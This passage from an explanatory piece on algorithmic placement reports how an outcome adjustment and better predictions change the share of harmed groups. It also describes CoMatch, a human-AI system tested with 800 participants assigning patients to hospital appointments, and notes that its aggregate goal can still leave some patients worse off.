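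The adjustment helps most when a quarter of placements are shuffled, reducing the share of harmed groups from 55% to 45%. An algorithm that knew the true job chances would harm 24% of groups. Better predictions would therefore prevent more harm than the adjustment does, but not all of it, because even the placements with the best chances can turn out badly for a particular group.

Lee and colleagues suggest studying algorithms that support the people making placements instead of replacing them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) tests such a system, called CoMatch, on a related problem. In the study, 800 participants assigned patients to hospital appointments, and CoMatch divided the assignments between the person and an algorithm. CoMatch is meant to achieve an expected result at least as good as either would alone. Because that result is the total for all patients,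 CoMatch could meet this goal and still give some patients a worse appointment than the person would have chosen.
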